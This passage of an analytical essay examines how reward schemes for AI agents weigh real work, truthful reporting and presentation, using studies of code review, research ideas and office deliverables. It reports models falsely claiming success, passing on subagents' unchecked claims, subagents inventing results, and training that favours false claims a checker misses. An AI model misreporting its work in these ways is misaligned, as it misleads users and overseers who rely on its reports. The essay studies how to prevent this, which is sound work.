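System cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks, offer some evidence. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding. These entries confirm that the problem occurs outside the researchers' tests, but they don't identify its cause.

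According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 attributes false claims by an older model, o3, to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI knows how it trained o3, so its explanation deserves some weight, though it isn't a controlled experiment. The explanation also concerns the appearance of success, which false statements can create as easily as polished wording.

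OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models that admitted failure. In the incentive example, this raises h, the reward for an admission. Smyth and colleagues point out that the GPT-5.6 models, which came after this change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Nobody tested the same models without the change, so this figure doesn't show that it failed. The reviews were also tedious rather than impossible, so a model could have learned to admit that it can't do something without learning to admit that it stopped early.

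The overclaiming could have other causes. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported. In that case, every reward would have gone to a true report, but training would never have taught the model that doing the work mattered more than reporting it. A model might also lose track of which of 519 documents it has opened. Or it might have picked up the habit of ending with "Done" from human-written documents, before anyone rewarded it.

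Researchers could test the effect of the reward by training two copies of a model on the same tasks. Graders would read only the first copy's reports, but would read the second copy's reports and also inspect its work. If the first copy made more false claims, the difference would be due to what the graders could see. To isolate the effect of style, the researchers would need to train more copies, varying the tone of the rewarded reports but keeping the factual claims the same.

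### What a clear report is worth

Someone who defends rewarding style could reply that the report is part of what the user wants. A developer who gets 20 changed files with no explanation has to work out what happened. A clear report lists what changed, what the agent tested and what still needs checking. A report that mentions the untested part in the first line is more useful to the developer than one that leaves it until the second page, even if both agents made the same changes.

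Clear wording matters in a work report because of its effect on the reader, not as an end in itself. That effect also depends on the report being true. Suppose an agent has reviewed 60 of 100 files and writes, "I read 60 files. I did not open the payments folder." A manager with an hour to spare now knows where to spend it. If the agent instead writes, "I read all 100 files and found no serious problems," the equally clear wording makes the false claim easier to believe, and the manager may spend the hour on something else.

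A precise false claim is easier to check than a vague one. A user can test "All 40 tests pass" by running the tests, while "Everything looks good" gives the user nothing definite to check. But this helps only users who check, and many people read a report so that they don't have to repeat the work.

An honest report can be just as clear. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent tested a plugin, an add-on to a larger program, with a stand-in for that program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent could have reported the successful test with the stand-in and added that it hadn't yet checked the plugin in the real program. That would take two short sentences, and the user would know what to try next. But a rater who saw only the two reports might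 well prefer the original, in which the agent said the plugin should start normally.

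## Code, research and documents: scoring the work and its presentation separately

A developer who trains coding agents could have one person test a plugin that an agent built and another judge the agent's report about it. A plugin that hangs would then score badly however well the report was written. But work and presentation aren't always this easy to separate. People have to read code as well as run it, a research paper is itself a piece of writing, and a slide is no use if its text runs off the edge.

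The style of what the user keeps and uses, such as code or a document, is part of the product, while the style of the message presenting it is only part of how the product is described.

### Code that passes its tests

A program runs the same way whether a variable is named "x7" or "unpaid_total", but someone who has to change the program next year will understand "unpaid_total" much faster. Readability is therefore a quality of the program. It benefits the maintainers, who look after the program and decide which changes to adopt. A polished summary of a change, by contrast, may only save them some time on the day they review it.

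Developers often judge an agent's code with automated tests, which run the code and compare the results with the correct ones. These tests don't check whether the names in the code are well chosen, and METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes other problems they miss. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts. The researchers then examined 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to adopt. The table shows what was wrong with them.

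| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Breaches of formatting and similar rules | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Problems outside the main function were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed, although four submissions are too few to support a firm conclusion. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair the submissions that passed, about a third of the 1.3 hours the maintainers had taken to do the tasks.

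These were the researchers' own judgments, so for a larger study METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three projects. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust for the maintainers' strictness, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

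The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons: the change didn't solve the problem, it broke something else in the project, or its code was poor, for example because it ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models', and the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. But The Decoder, a technology news site reporting on the study, stressed that many of the rejected changes simply didn't work. The tests therefore missed some functional failures as well as most failures of style.

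The 68% figure suggests that acceptance is partly a matter of taste, since all the human changes had once been good enough. Most of the disagreement was over final details. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to acceptable.

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after review. METR also thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and developers have released stronger models since.

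Readability is part of the outcome here, but it probably isn't an end in itself. In its earlier study, METR considers whether standards for documentation and formatting might matter less once AI agents do more maintenance, since agents have memorised more and type faster than people. It thinks this somewhat unlikely, because tidy code seems useful in any large project. But that is a reason to value tidiness as a means, and few maintainers would miss it in a program that no person or machine ever had to read again.

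### Research ideas before and after the experiments

A maintainer can at least read the code. Someone who judges a research proposal has to judge work that nobody has done yet.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured how far such judgments hold up. They started with proposals about language models that experts had already rated, some written by human researchers and the rest by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They randomly assigned one proposal to each of 43 researchers, within the researcher's preferred subjects. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the experiments and wrote short papers about them. Then 58 expert reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

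These are the average scores, from 1 to 10, before and after the experiments:

| Measure | Human ideas (19) | AI ideas (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, the AI's scored higher than the human ones on every measure. After they were tried, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more and ended up lower on every measure, although with only 43 projects the final differences could be due to chance. A reward based on the first ratings would have taught a model to produce ideas like the AI's.

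The early reviewers often assumed the method would work. One called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" and would give a favourable verdict only if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method had beaten simpler ones, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that hardly any early reviewers had mentioned.

Some AI proposals also called for more work than a researcher could do in three months. One drew praise for a planned study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with a language model acting as judge, and a reviewer of the finished project complained about the substitution. Six of the AI's ideas and none of the human ones were changed in this way, but excluding those six doesn't change the overall result.

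None of this shows that the AI's proposals won because they were better worded. Their ideas were different, and a promise to interview native speakers is part of a proposal's content. But even expert reviewers overrated the proposals, because an idea's effectiveness, like the taste of Nelson's experience goods, can be judged only by trying it. The study used a 2024 model and covered only new ways of prompting language models, so the gap may differ for today's models and for other kinds of research.

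### Papers graded by the people who knew the answer

A finished paper gives a reviewer much more to evaluate than a proposal does. It is part deliverable, because readers use its explanation and argument, and part work report, because it describes experiments run on a computer they can't see.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found reviewers who could judge both the work and its presentation. The team gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further computing power for experiments. One or more of the people who wrote the original paper, having spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as they would a submission to a leading AI conference.

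| Score | Paper on the personas of language models | Paper on detecting shifts in tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both papers' overall scores were rejections. The paper on personas scored higher on quality and overall, but lower on clarity. Two papers can't show how clarity and quality are generally related, but a rater who judged quality by clarity would have ranked these two in the wrong order.

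The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, but failed at choosing which experiments to run. They tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, gave up the most ambitious ideas within ten hours, and reported weak negative results as findings. Their writing was also poor. Kirgis and colleagues had found the submitted versions inscrutable and told the agents to make them more accessible, yet one grader still described the prose as "dense and heavily hedged".

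Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the final papers. Subagents had invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was instructed to double-check their work, caught every case.

The agents became more honest partly by becoming less ambitious. When automatic reviewers criticised a draft, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of designing a better experiment. Each caveat made the paper more accurate, but the research stayed weak and the prose became harder to follow. Rewarding truthful reports carries this risk, because an agent can avoid false claims by claiming very little.

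The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. They repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures.

### Slides, spreadsheets and memos

In office work, layout is often part of the product. A finance director who asks for a slide deck will show it to the board, and an unreadable chart spoils the presentation even if its figures are right.

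In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had experts compare finished office work by people and AI models. They collected tasks from 44 occupations and tested the models on 220 of those tasks. An expert in the occupation saw the request and its reference files, then ranked the unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best-performing model, as good as or better than the human professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

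Claude was particularly good at document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 at following instructions and calculating correctly. When GPT-5 lost to the human professional, formatting errors were the main reason. The other three models in this part of the analysis lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions. Presentation therefore seems to explain a good deal of Claude's overall lead over GPT-5.

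Patwardhan and colleagues then gave GPT-5 long instructions for checking its work, which included converting each page to an image and looking at it. Stray black squares, which had appeared in over half of its PDFs, disappeared. The share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often than before. The instructions also asked for checks on correctness and completeness, so better formatting may not explain the whole gain.

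The experts had good reason to reward these changes, since a PDF full of black squares is worse for the client. The instruction had different rules for the covering message, which could be no longer than four sentences and had to mention any part of the task that the model couldn't complete.

A preference between two documents doesn't record how much is wrong with the worse one, so a win rate counts a dangerous document and a slightly untidy one equally as losses. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to review a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost. The experts most often rated its work acceptable but not as good as the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

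Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a newer test that scores the analysis and its presentation separately. Its 91 tasks are set in four simulated business projects, with nearly 2,000 files of emails, messages and company documents. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, grades each deliverable against pass-or-fail checks, such as whether it uses the right evidence. It also compares the deliverable with another model's version twice, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. When the test launched in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best results on the checks, but passed all of them on only 3% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, which did less well on the checks, shared the lead on presentation.

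The models with the best presentation also looked at their own pages far more often. Fable 5 did so about 21 times per task and Opus 4.8 about 12 times, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview hardly ever did. This fits the result with GPT-5 and suggests that good layout in these tasks comes partly from careful work.

The separate scores became useful in September 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra. Astra's combined score was about 90 points higher than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did better on the checks and the analysis but worse on presentation, where Sol still ranked first. Someone who needs correct figures might reasonably choose a different model from someone who needs attractive slides, but they couldn't see why from the combined score alone.

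Astra also scored about 45 points lower than Sol on Artificial Analysis's own version of GDPval, which ranks models by blind comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Sol should win about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra's lower score could come from worse presentation or from doing less work, since it took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45.

### Adding up three scores

A developer could use separate scores like these in training. Let each of the following run from 0 to 1:

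- O is for the work, which somebody checks directly. For code, it covers readability as well as whether the program runs.
- F is for the report's truth to the record of what the agent did.
- S is for presentation, meaning how well the agent wrote and laid out its reply.

The simplest reward is a weighted sum, such as

R = 0.5 × O + 0.1 × F + 0.4 × S

Suppose that two agents both fail to fix a bug (the scores and weights are invented). One admits it in slightly clumsy prose, and the other claims success in an elegant report that gets most of its facts wrong. Their rewards are

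honest report: 0.5 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.34

polished overclaim: 0.5 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.40

The overclaiming reply loses 0.06 for its false statements but gains 0.12 for its polish. Scoring the three things separately achieves nothing, because the developer then adds the scores together.

The developer can prevent this by counting S only when F is 1, so that a report that contradicts the record gets no points for presentation. The table also includes two agents that did fix the bug.

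| Agent | O | F | S | Plain sum | S counts only if F = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed and said so | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Failed and claimed success | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Succeeded, with an accurate report | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Succeeded, with one false detail in the report | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

With the condition in place, the agent earns a much higher reward for admitting failure than for hiding it. It still earns 0.5 more for success than for an admitted failure when the reports are equally good, so it has as much reason as before to finish the work. Raising the reward for admissions, as discussed in the earlier example of false claims, would have narrowed that difference.

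Changing the weights is a weaker remedy. With weights of 0.2 on truth and 0.3 on presentation, the honest report would score 0.38 and the overclaim 0.35. But suppose F is the share of statements that are true, and an agent writes nine true sentences about what it tried and one false one, "The bug is fixed." Its F is 0.9, and with the same presentation score of 0.9 it scores 0.45, more than the honest report. The false sentence is the one that matters to the user, but it lowers the score by only 0.02.

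F also has to fall when a report leaves out something important, such as files the agent never opened.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* page also describes Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test that already uses a stricter condition. It checks legal documents against their sources and gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, meaning an invented fact or source that matters, even if the document meets every other criterion. That makes sense for a legal memo, because the lawyer will rely on the text. It would be too harsh for the bug fix, because a working program is still useful even if its author miscounted the tests.

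### A letter, an explanation and a bug fix

No single set of weights suits every request. These might be reasonable for three of the examples used so far:

| Request | Work (O) | Truth to the record (F) | Presentation (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A condolence letter | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| An explanation of why the sky is blue | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| A bug fix | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The letter is mostly wording, with little else to check beyond the names and the length the sender asked for, so S is a score of the product itself. The scorer should ignore the chatbot's cheerful introduction. If a stiff letter has a presentation score of 0.3 and a warm one has 0.9, and both are otherwise faultless, they earn 0.51 and 0.93. With the bug-fix weights they would earn 0.93 and 0.99, and training would hardly distinguish between them.

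The record here is what the sender told the chatbot. If the warm letter recalls a fishing trip that never happened, its F might be 0.5. A plain sum would still give it 0.88, well above the stiff but truthful letter. If S counts only when F is 1, it scores 0.25, which seems right for a letter that would bewilder the widow. But a scorer who applied the rule literally would also reject "He lit up every room", and a letter without such phrases would be poor.

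The explanation needs a different condition. A chatbot that gives an elegant but wrong account of the blue sky may not have misreported anything it did, so F can be 1. With O at 0 and S at 0.9, it earns 0.46, of which 0.36 is for elegance. If readers value an elegant explanation only on condition that it's right, as in Korsgaard's frying pan example, S should count only when the facts in O are correct. The wrong explanation would then earn 0.10. The same condition would be a mistake for the bug fix, because a clear account of a failure helps the user decide what to do next.

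A developer could also shift some of the weight on presentation to its effect on the reader. After people read the explanation, the developer could ask them why sunsets are red and count the right answers. A tidy layout would then earn a reward only to the extent that it helped readers understand.

For the bug fix, the small weight on presentation helps even without the condition on F. When the weighted scores are simply added, the honest report of failure scores 0.16 and the overclaim 0.13. But the report with nine true sentences and one false one scores 0.18, higher than the honest report, so the condition on F is still necessary.

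A developer would have to decide which weights apply to each request, and many requests are mixed. For example, someone may ask an agent to fix a bug and draft an apology to the affected customers. Scoring the fix and the apology separately would be better than looking for weights that suit both.

### When nobody can check the work

The scheme depends on O, which often takes the longest to score. Checking an idea took 103 hours in Si and colleagues' study, and Patwardhan and colleagues' experts took over an hour for each comparison. A rater can judge a chatbot's tone in seconds.

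If the developer leaves O out when it isn't available, only the weights of 0.1 and 0.4 remain, and presentation accounts for 80% of the reward. Letting a rater guess O from the report is no better, because a confident report would then raise the scores for both the work and its presentation, as it did with Advani's automatic judges. So whoever scores the work shouldn't read the agent's account of it first.

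A developer who can check only one task in ten could choose the tasks at random and count each checked result ten times. On average, this gives the same reward as checking everything. But each checked result then has a very large effect, so training needs many more examples before the lucky and unlucky results even out. The agent also mustn't be able to tell which tasks the developer will check.

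The quality of some work, such as medical advice, may never become clear, however much a developer spends on assessing it. A developer might do better not to train on ratings of such advice at all than to train on ratings that mainly reward a kind manner.

### Scorers that get it wrong

A direct check can also be mistaken. In METR's later study, maintainers wouldn't have adopted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but about 8 minutes when it was based on the maintainers' judgments.

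Tests can fail good work too. OpenAI warns that tests from open-source projects can be overly strict because they were written to check one particular solution. But when maintainers looked at a few changes that had failed the tests, METR found that the tests had rejected a valid change on only 1 of 27 tasks. FrontierCode 2.0, a newer benchmark on Artificial Analysis's list, avoids relying on tests alone by grading agents on whether a maintainer would adopt the change.

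Automatic reviewers of research vary even more. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents access to several. One recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. The others were much more critical, but it isn't clear that they were more accurate, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews written by language models concentrate on technical validity and give less attention to novelty than experts' reviews do.

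A checker of F doesn't have to be perfect. In the example with the original weights, suppose that it misses the false claims in a share m of overclaiming reports and gives them an F of 1. An overclaim that escapes earns 0.1 + 0.36 = 0.46, and one that doesn't earns 0.04, so the average is

0.46 × m + 0.04 × (1 − m) = 0.04 + 0.42 × m

This exceeds the 0.34 for an honest report only if the checker misses more than about 71% of overclaims. FaithDetector missed far fewer. But if the same false claim also persuades whoever scores the work, an overclaim that the checker misses scores 0.96, and overclaiming scores better than honesty once the checker misses about 33%. This is another reason to keep the scorers separate. Training will also tend to raise m, since the agent scores highest with the kinds of false claim that the checker misses.

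### One slip in an honest report

The condition on F penalizes honest mistakes heavily. In the table, the agent that fixed the bug but got one detail wrong lost 0.36, even though its user has a working program and may not care whether 39 or 40 tests passed.

Longer reports would lose reward most often. If an honest agent gets each statement wrong by accident 2% of the time, a report with 10 statements has an 82% chance of containing no mistakes, and one with 30 has a 55% chance. The agent could therefore raise its average reward by telling the user less, or by writing "Everything looks good" instead of something a checker could test, so a developer's attempt to make reports truthful might make them vague.

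Multiplying S by F would raise the score of the agent with one wrong detail from 0.59 to 0.91. But the agent that failed and wrote nine true sentences plus the false "The bug is fixed" would score 0.41, more than the 0.34 for admitting the failure. The calculation treats both agents alike because each made one false statement in ten.

They differ in whether the user would act differently on learning the truth. The developer could therefore withhold S only for false statements and omissions that would change what the user does, as Harvey LAB-AA does for material hallucinations, and deduct a little from F for the rest. Someone then has to judge which errors matter, and even a small one can be important. For example, if the fortieth test covered payments, the difference between 39 and 40 is what the user most needed to know.

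Agents can also catch some of their own mistakes before anyone scores the report, as Kirgis and colleagues' main agents did when they checked their subagents' results. A developer could give the agent its own log and a chance to correct the report, then apply the strict condition to the corrected version. This would take extra computing time on every task, but it would give an honest agent less reason to keep its reports short.
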